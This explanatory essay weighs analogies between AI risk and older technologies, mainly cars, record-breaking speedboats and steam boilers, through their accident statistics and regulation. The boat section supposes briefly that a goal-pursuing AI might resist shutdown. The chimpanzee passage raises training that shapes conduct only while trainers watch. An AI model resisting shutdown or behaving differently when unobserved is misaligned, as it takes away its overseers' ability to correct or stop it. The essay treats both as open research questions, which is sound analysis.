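# Past Dangerous Technologies as Evidence about AI Risk

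## How an argument from a past technology to AI works

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the history of older technologies as evidence of whether people can safely control a powerful new one. One side argues that people learned to live with boilers, aircraft and reactors, so they can learn to live with AI. The other side replies that people learned from accidents, and that an accident with AI may leave no chance to learn. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists nuclear power, the internet and aviation as frequent comparisons in the study of AI governance. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay against fears of runaway AI, cites railroads, automobiles, radio, recombinant DNA and automated trading, and argues that AI needs thoughtful regulation just as they did.

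The technology AI is compared to can affect how the law regulates it. Goel reports in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* that Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, compares current systems to cars, aircraft and medicines, and wants a regulator modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. He says more powerful AI could come to resemble nuclear materials and need far stricter oversight. Someone who accepts the aircraft comparison but rejects the nuclear one would write a different law from someone who accepts both.

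Developers train current AI systems rather than designing them part by part. They set up a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and use an automatic procedure to change the numbers slightly, again and again, until the outputs score well. Developers can read every number, but reading a number does not show what it does. This is one reason why alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, is a research problem rather than something developers can simply specify.

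Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some people close to the work put the odds high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen worries more about humans who use AI to hurt other humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to seeing AI as something like a separate species. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet.

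### One history of the car, two lessons

In July 2023 Bill Gates argued that society could manage AI as it had managed earlier upheavals. The first car crash came soon after the first cars, he wrote, but "we didn't ban cars" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Governments introduced speed limits, safety standards, licenses and drunk-driving laws. In a longer extract at OODA Loop, Gates places AI in the uncertain period before speed limits and seat belts, which suggests that early accidents are a stage a technology passes through.

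Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already drawn the opposite lesson from cars in NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017). He says that people messed up with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, and messed up with cars and then invented the seat belt. He agrees that learning from mistakes worked in those cases, but thinks it is an awful strategy for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, where even one mistake is too many.

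Gates, Tegmark and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about whether the conditions that let people fix the car's safety problems will still hold for AI. They do not dispute the car's history, so more research on seat belts would not change their minds. In Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of Tegmark's book on AI, Hanson argues that technology has mostly grown gradually, without huge surprising leaps, so it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent more of them. By Hanson's account, Tegmark accepts this for technology in general, and even for the AI seen so far, but makes an exception for future AI. To judge whether the conditions that helped with the car will hold for AI, one has to know what they were.

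### Which shared features count

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from analogy. Because two things share some features, we infer that they probably share another. An argument from a past technology to AI can be written in three lines.

1. The old technology had features A, B and C, and it had outcome Q.
2. AI has features A, B and C.
3. So AI will probably have outcome Q.

The last line could be false. The comparison doesn't fail just because a car and a chatbot look nothing alike. *Analogy* (Gentner 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Gates's comparison is an analogy of this kind, based on a sequence in which a machine hurts people, people notice, they make rules, and the harm falls.

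The strength of such an argument depends on how each similarity or difference affects the conclusion, so it can't be measured by counting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and Mars is frozen too, so perhaps it has simple life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so life is more likely on ancient Mars than on present-day Mars.

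In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse turned this idea into two conditions. The first, her causal condition, is that the shared features must be causally related to Q in the old case. The second is that the new case must not be known to lack the properties on which that causal relation depends. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by analogy with fluid flow, then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so the analogy failed Hesse's second condition, however many resemblances remained.

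Hesse's conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its color, crooked path and smell, and inferred that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, only a strong correlation, but the inference was still good. Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for such cases. Bartha requires a clear connection in the old case between the shared features and the outcome, which may be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A disanalogy is a difference between two things that weakens an inference from one to the other, and for Bartha it defeats the inference only when it affects that connection.

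Franklin could end his argument by calling for an experiment. Nobody wants to test by experiment whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, so the argument about AI has to rely more on the comparison than Franklin's did.

The same test applies to Gates's argument. The outcome Q is the fall in road deaths. Deaths fell because crashes killed a few people at a time, in public, and left survivors who could count the dead and change the rules. The argument depends on these features, so it doesn't matter that a car burns gasoline and an AI system runs on computer chips. A known difference in one of these features would matter a great deal, and Tegmark alleges one. He argues that after a first serious mistake with superintelligence, there might be nobody left who could change the rules.

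Some similarities between a past technology and AI don't support the argument that AI will become safer too. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) describes how the wealthy owners and makers of Britain's first cars quickly formed a small but powerful lobby, and it accuses Meta, a large AI developer, of consistently resisting effective controls today. If both descriptions are fair, cars and AI have one more thing in common, but it doesn't strengthen the argument, because Britain's roads became safer in spite of the lobby.

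How strong an analogy must be also depends on how much the conclusion asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a claim that something is probable to some degree from a claim that it deserves investigation. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid concluded from the planets' similarities to the Earth only that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. Many comparisons with AI are strong enough to support a conclusion like Reid's but far too weak to support a numerical probability.

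John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy is justified by particular facts about the systems being compared, and those facts have to be found case by case. Hesse's and Bartha's accounts would require much the same research. For example, someone arguing from boilers to AI would first need to know why boilers stopped exploding.

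### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Much of the public argument about AI omits this work. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) collects ten comparisons from well-known people, who liken AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus, a corporation and an unseen actress. Barnett complains that these comparisons give listeners the impression that a specific, credible model of AI exists when none does.

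Barnett's own position is milder than the complaint. He accepts using an analogy to explain an unfamiliar concept or evoke a picture, as long as nobody mistakes it for an argument. An analogy can also supply a member of a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case supposedly belongs. One can then try to estimate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Barnett thinks an analogy used this way can be evidence, but only weak evidence until someone does the analysis rigorously.

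Barnett thinks these arguments usually go wrong in the choice of comparison. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, passing on a comparison from another podcast, likened training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear your face off when grown. Barnett asks why the comparison is to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee shows it is logically possible for a carefully raised system to turn out misaligned, but argues that it doesn't show this is likely, and that the retriever would have suggested the opposite.

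Applying Bartha's test is more useful here than trading animal analogies. A hand-reared chimpanzee is dangerous because a few years of kind treatment do not remove what it inherited from wild ancestors, whereas a retriever is safe because breeders selected for temperament over many generations. The question is therefore whether training changes an AI system's dispositions as deeply as breeding changes a dog's, or only shapes its conduct while trainers are watching. Comparing the two animals helps identify this question but cannot settle it.

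Barnett's remedy is to search deliberately for all the relevant examples, including those that don't fit the pattern, before working out a base rate. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post that collects such comparisons, places the same burden on anyone who uses an analogy as evidence. Its running example is the argument that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. An opponent can deny that cigarette regulation is justified, or reply that cigarettes are addictive and AI is not. The proponent then has to name the property that supports the conclusion, perhaps that both impose risks to which people cannot meaningfully consent. The argument can then be made without mentioning cigarettes, though a past case still has some value as evidence that the property has the effect the proponent claims.

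Barnett would go further and replace most analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself, but commenters on the post doubted that this is possible. Barnett had sketched an alternative picture in which people deliberately shape AI systems to fill human-shaped roles and society absorbs them gradually, calling it a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". One of the commenters, Davidmanheim, replied that this is reasoning by analogy with extra steps. Calling this extrapolation straightforward assumes that steady change is simpler or likelier than exponential or sudden change, and no explicit model supports that assumption. Readers can at least see what the argument is when an analogy is made openly.

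Barnett had said the sketch was an evocative picture, not an argument, so the reply does not show that he contradicted himself. It does limit what he can demand, because nobody can observe a system that does not exist yet, and a forecast about one has to assume that some pattern from the past will continue. Choosing that pattern means choosing a comparison, even if the forecaster does not call it one.

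Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested as a working rule that people present each analogy with a plausible rival, then explain why theirs is better or where AI lies between the two. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) includes a pair of analogies that can be compared this way. Skeptics have likened concern about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A reply quoted in the survey likens AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, drink or eat on arrival. Comparing the two exposes a factual disagreement. The skeptics' version treats the danger as remote and the project as one that nobody is pursuing, while the reply describes a project already under way with huge scientific and technical resources behind it. It is easy to check whether AI development is already under way on that scale.

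The rule works only if the rival analogy is a fair one, because a weak rival makes the favored analogy look better than it is. When Leong praised the podcast for comparing the chimpanzee analogy with a picture of AI as a tool like Google Maps, Barnett objected that hardly any well-informed optimists think of AI that way.

### Four questions for every case

If the shared features have to be the ones that produced the outcome, then we need to explain what made each past technology safe or kept it dangerous. The most likely causes are how well people understood the technology, how its failures showed, whom they harmed, and who could enforce a rule. Amodei (2026) gives an overlapping list for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing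 or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Britain's early cars show how these questions apply to a real case. Marc Andreessen, an investor who sits on Meta's board, has compared resistance to AI with the "red flag" laws of nineteenth-century Britain, which made a man with a flag walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Crooked Timber replies that lawmakers had aimed those laws at steam traction engines, which might scare horses, and that they dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. They fully repealed the laws in 1896, when England had a few dozen cars at most.

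Lack of understanding was never the obstacle to making British roads safer. Mechanics knew how cars worked, and people could see without new science that faster cars are more dangerous to pedestrians. AI developers, by contrast, are still trying to find out what goes on inside the systems they have trained.

The failures were just as easy to see, because cars killed people in the open, one or a few at a time, and anyone could count the deaths. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) takes comfort from this pattern, arguing that because people died as soon as cars, airplanes and railroads came into use, the risks of a new technology usually appear early. One therefore has to ask how soon a past technology's failures came, whether the early ones were small, and whether they resembled the large ones enough for people to learn from them about the large ones.

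Yet the danger from cars, though visible and well understood, grew for decades because the people who enjoyed the speed were mostly not the people it killed. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain. About 70% were pedestrians and cyclists, and barely one household in ten owned a car. Little changed until the victims organized, through bodies such as the Pedestrians Association.

Rules alone had not protected people on Britain's roads. A limit of 14 miles per hour replaced the red flag law, and Parliament soon raised it to 20. Drivers largely ignored it, and in 1931, after 35 years of speed limits, the government scrapped it. In 1935 a limit of 30 miles per hour came into force in built-up areas, and police in unmarked cars pulled speeders over and fined them, more than 75,000 times in the first calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. One year is thin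 evidence for any single measure, but the contrast with the earlier limits suggests that enforcement mattered, and Gates's list of sensible rules leaves enforcement out. In AI policy, the corresponding power would be the power to block or delay an unsafe model, which Amodei wants to give governments.

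## Why speedboats look safe or deadly depending on what is counted

Gates and Tegmark disagreed about the lesson of the car, but they agreed that people had learned to make cars safer. Speedboats are a simple example of a technology whose safety is harder to agree on. Family motorboats and record-breaking boats are both fast hulls that skim over the water. Family motorboats look fairly safe, but about half the people who have tried for the world record in record-breaking boats have died. Anyone who wanted to draw a lesson about AI from speedboats would first have to decide which boats to count.

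### Thirteen people and eleven million boats

The Australian Ken Warby set the current water speed record in October 1978, averaging 317.59 mph in a boat he had built in his backyard. Only two people have officially challenged it since, Lee Taylor in 1980 and Craig Arfons in 1989, and both died in the attempt. By the usual count, thirteen people have attempted the record since June 1930, and seven of them (54%) died trying.

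Even this small count depends on which deaths are included. Six drivers died: Henry Segrave, John Cobb, Mario Verga, Donald Campbell, Taylor and Arfons. Segrave's co-driver died with him, which may be how the total reaches seven. Segrave had already set a new record that day and crashed on an extra run. Taylor had called off his attempt because of bad conditions and was making a test run to avoid disappointing the spectators. Counting only drivers killed during official record attempts would give a lower figure.

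For ordinary boats, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Recreational Boating Statistics 2024* (2025) gives 556 deaths and 11,674,073 registered vessels. That is 4.8 deaths per 100,000 vessels, or one death a year for every 21,000 boats. Boating Industry's *Coast Guard Reports Lowest-Ever Three-Year Fatality Figures* (2026) gives 568 deaths for 2025 and reports that the rate rose slightly. If the number of vessels had stayed the same, the new rate would be 4.9.

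The death rate of 54%, or about 54,000 per 100,000, is more than 11,000 times the rate for family boats, but this ratio means very little because the first rate is per person over all their attempts and the second is per vessel per year. A registered vessel may carry six people every weekend or spend the whole year in a garage. Campbell set seven records in one boat before he died in it, and each record took two runs, so his risk per run was much lower than 54%. The number of deaths per year in official attempts has been zero since 1989 because nobody has officially tried to break the record.

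The Coast Guard also warns about using registered boats as the denominator for its death rate. Many states do not register boats without motors, yet the rate includes deaths in those boats, and canoes, kayaks and paddleboards accounted for 143 of the 556 deaths in 2024. Hours on the water, which the Coast Guard estimated in a 2018 survey, would be a better measure. Record runs last minutes at most, so the gap between the death rates for record attempts and ordinary boating would still be enormous if measured per hour.

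The death rate also depends on which incidents are counted. The Coast Guard excludes sanctioned events in boats used only for racing, so a crash at such an event would not raise the death rate for family boats. In January 2024 it also narrowed its definition of a reportable incident, which it expected to lower counted deaths by 3.0%. Counted deaths fell by 1.4% that year. The record low rate of 2024 may therefore be due more to the new definition than to safer boating.

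### How going faster flips a boat

A boat at rest floats because it pushes aside its own weight in water. When a boat with a planing hull accelerates, its sloping underside drives water downward and the water pushes the hull up. With less of its hull in the water, the boat has less drag, so the same engine can drive it faster. At full speed, the hydroplanes used for record attempts have most of the hull clear of the water and run on three small surfaces, usually two on floats at the front, called sponsons, and one at the back.

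Air now flows under the hull, which starts to act like a wing. The lift from the air is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the hull and C a number that grows as the nose tilts up. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, but the boat weighs the same as before. The tilt is the more dangerous part. If a wave raises the nose, C grows and so does the lift, and if enough of that lift acts ahead of the boat's center of gravity it raises the nose further. Up to some critical angle the boat's weight can still bring the nose back down. Beyond it the boat goes over backwards, and because lift grows with speed, the critical angle shrinks as the boat goes faster.

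Ken and Lew Norris, who designed Bluebird K7 for Donald Campbell in the 1950s, knew about this danger. They kept the center of gravity low and tried to limit the lift toward the front. Because Cobb's boat Crusader had broken up at about 210 mph in 1952, they built K7 to withstand roughly three times Crusader's loads. They designed it for 250 mph, but Campbell had reached 276 mph by the end of 1964, and in 1966 he fitted a more powerful engine to try for 300. At the same tilt, the air lifts the hull 1.44 times as hard at 300 mph as at 250 mph.

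On January 4, 1967, on Coniston Water in northwest England, Campbell's first run averaged nearly 298 mph. He needed a return run for the record to count, and he turned straight back without refueling, which left the boat lighter. Keith Mitchell and Neil Sheppard, who later studied film of the crash frame by frame, put his top speed on the second run at 328 mph. The right-hand sponson repeatedly bounced clear of the water. Then K7 pitched up past its safe angle of about 5.5 degrees, took off, somersaulted and hit the lake nose first, killing Campbell instantly.

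Several things probably combined to cause the crash. The engine had cut out, and the loss of thrust made the boat less stable. A collision with a duck the day before had dented the fairing over a front spar. A hull also gets extra lift when it flies just above a surface, an effect that engineers then understood poorly. The sponson had already left the water on the first run, but only a camera at the far end of the lake caught it, and Campbell's team could not see it from where they were. His seven records, all at 276 mph or less, were poor evidence about what K7 would do above 300. Bridge designers have gone beyond their experience in the same way.

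### What protects people in ordinary boats

A family boat seldom goes fast enough for the air to lift its hull. Its manufacturer may sell thousands of the same design, so a fault that appears at ordinary speeds has many chances to be noticed. Most deaths in such boats have other causes. Among 2024 deaths with a cause known to the U.S. Coast Guard, 76% were drownings, and most of the dead had not been wearing a life jacket. Excessive speed was the primary cause of 26 deaths, compared with 92 for alcohol. The low death rate is therefore weak evidence that fast boats are safe, because so little of it is related to speed.

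Record drivers have far more skill than weekend boaters, so skill doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. It may still matter among weekend boaters. Boating Industry reports that, where the driver's training was known, 72% of deaths in 2025 occurred on boats whose drivers had received no safety instruction. But we can't judge the value of training from that figure without knowing what share of all drivers are untrained. If that share were also 72%, trained and untrained drivers would be having fatal accidents at the same rate.

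Safety rules have probably helped reduce boating deaths. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 let the Coast Guard set standards for how manufacturers build recreational boats, including enough flotation to keep many small boats from sinking when they fill with water. It also helped states pay for safety programs. Roughly 1,500 Americans a year died in boating accidents in the early 1970s, almost three times as many as now. Life jackets, training and habits also changed over those fifty years, so the Act can't explain the whole decline.

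A later measure, the engine cut-off switch, stops the engine if the driver falls out, so the boat cannot run on or circle back with its propeller turning. A cord or wireless tag worn by the driver triggers the switch. Since 2021, federal law has required drivers of many boats under 26 feet to use a cut-off switch at planing speed. In 2024, propellers struck people in 169 incidents and killed 30.

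The switch works only if the driver is wearing the cord, the fall triggers the switch, the engine stops, and stopping the engine makes the boat safe. The engine may not stop. During a test run in 1964, Taylor could not shut down his jet and hit the shore at over 100 mph. Stopping the engine generally makes a family boat safe, but K7's engine had already stopped when the boat took off.

A boat also does nothing to keep its engine running, but an AI system that pursues a goal might resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. If a system is known to resist, the comparison with boats fails Hesse's second condition, even if the switches work well on boats. If nobody knows whether it would resist, the only way to find out is to study that system.

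Racing boats flip fairly often, so teams try to make crashes survivable. In the 1980s, teams in the fastest class of hydroplanes began enclosing drivers in reinforced capsules, some with canopies from fighter jets. The capsules have helped at racing speeds, but enclosed cockpits did not save either of the men who challenged Warby's record. Taylor's capsule failed to float as planned, and he drowned. Arfons's stayed intact after his boat somersaulted at more than 350 mph, and divers pulled him out within three minutes, but he died in hospital.

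### Driving as fast as one can manage

*Humans can drive cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds mild grounds for hope about AI in the fact that most people control a dangerous machine every day without thinking much about it. As a child, the author could not see what kept a car on the road, since a tiny steering error would send it off within seconds and adults were clumsy. Part of the explanation is that a steering wheel is very good for making small corrections, but mostly people were more capable than the author had thought. The author hopes to be making a similar mistake about the difficulty of building safe AI, but later added that no real analogy between AI and cars was intended.

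One mistaken childhood impression is weak evidence, and commenters gave counterexamples. One wrote that most things are easier than they look, but that bug-free software is an exception because people are terrible at writing it. Another suggested that this is because a slightly wrong turn of the steering wheel usually does no harm, while a small error in code can have effects of any size. Others pointed out that engineers designed cars to suit human abilities.

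A different reply weakens the argument more. The author had noticed that people can only just drive, since a couple of drinks are enough to make it dangerous. A commenter suggested that this is because people drive as fast as their skill allows. Better drivers would go faster, until a few drinks made them crash too, and worse drivers would slow down. On this view, better driving would not widen the thin safety margin, which is the gap between the load a design can bear and the load it is expected to meet.

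K7 fits this pattern well. It was stronger and steadier than Crusader, and Campbell safely passed the speed at which Cobb had died. He used the improvement to go about a hundred miles per hour faster. If AI developers likewise respond to each gain in control by building a more capable system, a good safety record shows that they have stayed within what they can manage so far, but not how close they are to the limit.

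Ordinary drivers, however, have not traded all their safety gains for speed. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, close to the lowest rate on record. That still came to 16,750 deaths. One of the LessWrong commenters, looking at total deaths rather than deaths per mile, concluded that humans can't drive safely and only pretend they can. People who trade safety for speed also need some idea of where the limit is. Drivers learn this from near misses, but Campbell's team didn't notice the near miss on the first run.

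### Family boat or record attempt

In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) recalls that Londoners kept using fire after the Great Fire of 1666 but changed their building materials and regulations. Jones wants people to take the same approach to AI, building and deploying it so that it fits within human capabilities. Family boats are a fair example of machines that fit, but a boat making a record attempt can't be, since its purpose is to go faster than anyone has gone before.

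Some parts of the AI industry resemble ordinary boating, and others resemble attempts at the water speed record. A company that uses an established model to sort invoices is doing something many others have already tried. A developer training a more capable model than any before it is deliberately leaving the tested range, often in a race with rivals. The developer can answer that each step is small and followed by testing. That is reasonable, but Campbell could have said the same. He had raised his own record six times, by 9 to 16 mph each time, before his first run of 1967 beat it by 21 mph and his second went faster still.

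The record attempt is an imperfect comparison, even for someone who accepts it, because Campbell chose his risk and died alone, whereas a catastrophe with AI could kill people who had no part in the decision. The 54% therefore does not measure how much harm a failure would do. Which kind of boat a new AI model resembles depends on how far the model goes beyond those already tested, and on whether its developers would notice an early warning in time to stop. Better boating statistics would not settle this, just as a longer list of past technologies would not settle which of them belong in a count.

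## Steam boilers, inspection and who paid for explosions

Steam boiler owners had an easier problem than Campbell's team, who missed the warning on his first run because they could not see it. A boiler burst when the steam pressure exceeded its strength, and a simple gauge could show the pressure. Boilers are therefore a favorable case for the view that people can learn to control a dangerous machine from its accidents. Even so, 76 years passed between the first federal boiler law in the United States, in 1838, and the American engineers' boiler code of 1914.

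### How a boiler bursts

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Suppose it is a cylinder of diameter d and length L, with plates of thickness t, and the steam inside has a pressure p above that of the outside air. The steam pushes the top and bottom halves apart with a force of p × d × L. Two strips of metal hold the halves together, one along each side, and each has a cross-section of t × L. The stress in the metal, meaning the force on each unit of its area, is therefore

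σ = pd / 2t

In a boiler 42 inches across with plates a quarter of an inch thick, a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch (psi) produces a stress of 9,240 psi in the plates. If rust eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles, but the pressure gauge reads the same. Budimir (2025), in *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*, names rust as the most common cause of explosions.

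Low water was another cause. Water carries heat away from the metal around the fire, so if the level drops too far, the exposed metal overheats, softens and can give way at an ordinary pressure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why American steamboats mostly blew up at or near docks. Crews kept the fire burning during a stop to save time, but the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did.

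A safety valve is a weighted lid that lifts and lets steam out when the pressure gets too high. It works only if nobody adds weight to it. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that British boiler-minders quite often put bricks on the valve to get more pressure. One factory inspector doubted that even one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

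In 1830 even experts disagreed about what caused boiler explosions. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. After a steamboat explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people that year, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers read the report, and only 500 separate copies were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts from it in a new report and issued 10,000 copies.

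The problem was manageable because inspectors could measure both the load on a boiler and the load it could bear as pressure. Before anyone lit the fire, an inspector could check the safety margin by filling the boiler with cold water, pumping it well above its working pressure and looking for leaks. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed this test split without exploding.

### The American steamboat laws

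Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect. Congress passed its first steamboat inspection law in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people.

The 1838 Act required federal district judges to appoint inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. It did not define a safe boiler or require a water-pressure test. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, and inspectors had no other pay for the work, so a strict inspector risked losing fees. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little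 money to pay damages.

The law the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was far more specific. For a new boiler of the size in the example above, it set a maximum working pressure of 110 psi, and inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with that one. Every year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, the hot pipes inside the boiler, even when stopped. Anyone who weighed down a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison. Engineers and pilots of passenger steamers needed a license, which inspectors could revoke. The government now paid the inspectors, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones and met at least once a year to agree on rules.

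Langlois and colleagues estimated the effects of the two laws by comparing the number of explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 with the miles that passengers and crew traveled. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act. They estimate from their model that after the 1852 Act there were about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than expected from the earlier trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding on board.

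The risk had been falling long before the Act, from 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, as builders gradually improved boilers and crews gained experience. Langlois and colleagues extended the pre-Act trend to estimate the risk without the Act. Their estimate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, while the actual figure was 0.0022. By 1860 the estimate had fallen to 0.0037, and the actual figure was 0.0022. The Act may therefore have brought forward a decline that would have happened anyway. The 65% figure is also rough, because it rests on eight years of data after the Act, and because a new pump that kept feeding the boiler at the dock had come into wide use just before the Act passed.

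The worst steamboat disaster in American history happened under this law. On April 27, 1865, the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers newly freed from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 probably died. The 1852 Act had been law for more than twelve years, although Budimir writes that no uniform rules for boilers existed then. The rules failed because people broke them. The boat was carrying more than six times its capacity, and Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, recounts that a boilermaker at first refused to patch the damaged boiler without a fuller repair, then gave in to the crew.

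Congress responded in 1871 mainly by changing how the government enforced the rules. The new Act put inspections under a central authority, the Steamboat Inspection Service, and required all inspectors to have the same qualifications. It extended licensing to captains and chief mates, updated the boiler specifications and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. The U.S. Coast Guard does this work today.

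None of these Acts covered boilers on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Only 15 of the explosions were on vessels or in dry docks, while 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking mills.

In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts enacted boiler rules in 1908, over industry objections that the government was meddling in private business. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of its Boiler Code, which set out how to build boilers for use on land. The code had legal force only where a state or city adopted it.

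### France wrote standards and Britain left it to owners

France regulated boilers before any had exploded there. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes how a French minister heard about explosions in Britain and the United States and in 1823 banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a safety standard instead. By 1828 the minimum thickness of a boiler had a formula:

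t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimeters, d the diameter in centimeters and n the working pressure in atmospheres. The first term is the stress formula rearranged, and the extra 3 millimeters allow for wear. Even without them, the rule limited the stress to about 4,000 psi, less than half of what the American Act of 1852 allowed. A state mining engineer in each district checked the boilers once a year.

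Writing such a rule was easier in France, which had only about 200 steam engines at the start of the 1820s. Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817, so Parliament would have had to make owners replace them or exempt them from the standard. British owners argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that they already had good reason to prevent explosions, which cost them money. Parliament did not regulate factory boilers. Britain recorded 104 boiler explosions in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, though better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase.

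The strict French standard did not make French boilers safer than British ones. In the 1860s about 6 boilers in every 10,000 exploded each year in both countries. Among British boilers that insurance companies inspected, the figure was about 2. Fressoz also gives yearly rates for four countries in 1882–92, and dividing deaths by explosions gives the last column:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
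|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

The British rates are uncertain because nobody took a census of British boilers, but that uncertainty is too small to explain why the American rate is so much higher. Fressoz attributes the gap partly to the many boilers in remote sawmills, which often used poor machinery with little supervision.

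French inspectors looked at boilers only from the outside and mostly checked that the required devices were there. The British insurers' engineers inspected boilers five times a year, including once from the inside, and recorded how far corrosion had spread. France required thick plates, which gave a new boiler a large safety margin, but an inspector who never looked inside could not tell how much of that margin was left. In 1865 France dropped both the thickness rule and the yearly state inspection.

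Standards did more good at gasworks than with boilers. Around 1820, some London gasworks stored gas in old beer barrels, while the first Paris plants had to meet a standard. London had no comparable oversight until 1872. The boiler standard also did not clearly hold back invention. Its formula required thicker metal for wider vessels, which favored boilers that heated water in narrow tubes. The French engineer Julien Belleville developed one after 1850 and advertised it as explosion-proof, and the Royal Navy later bought it.

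### How insurers came to inspect boilers

In the winter of 1854–55, the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded Britain's first boiler inspection service, which became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. They wanted to prevent explosions and give the government no excuse to inspect their factories. Members paid 30 shillings a year per boiler for inspections and advice. The association refused to sell insurance because Fairbairn thought owners would take less care if they could collect money after an explosion, an effect economists now call moral hazard.

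Many owners wanted insurance anyway, and few joined the association. In 1859 its chief engineer left to help found a company that combined inspection with insurance. The association gave in and offered its own guarantee in 1864. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000.

The insurers dealt with moral hazard by inspecting the boilers they insured. One charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for an engineer's inspections and only 3 for the insurance. Premiums rose with a boiler's size and, above all, its age, because the companies had learned that wear caused more explosions than bad design.

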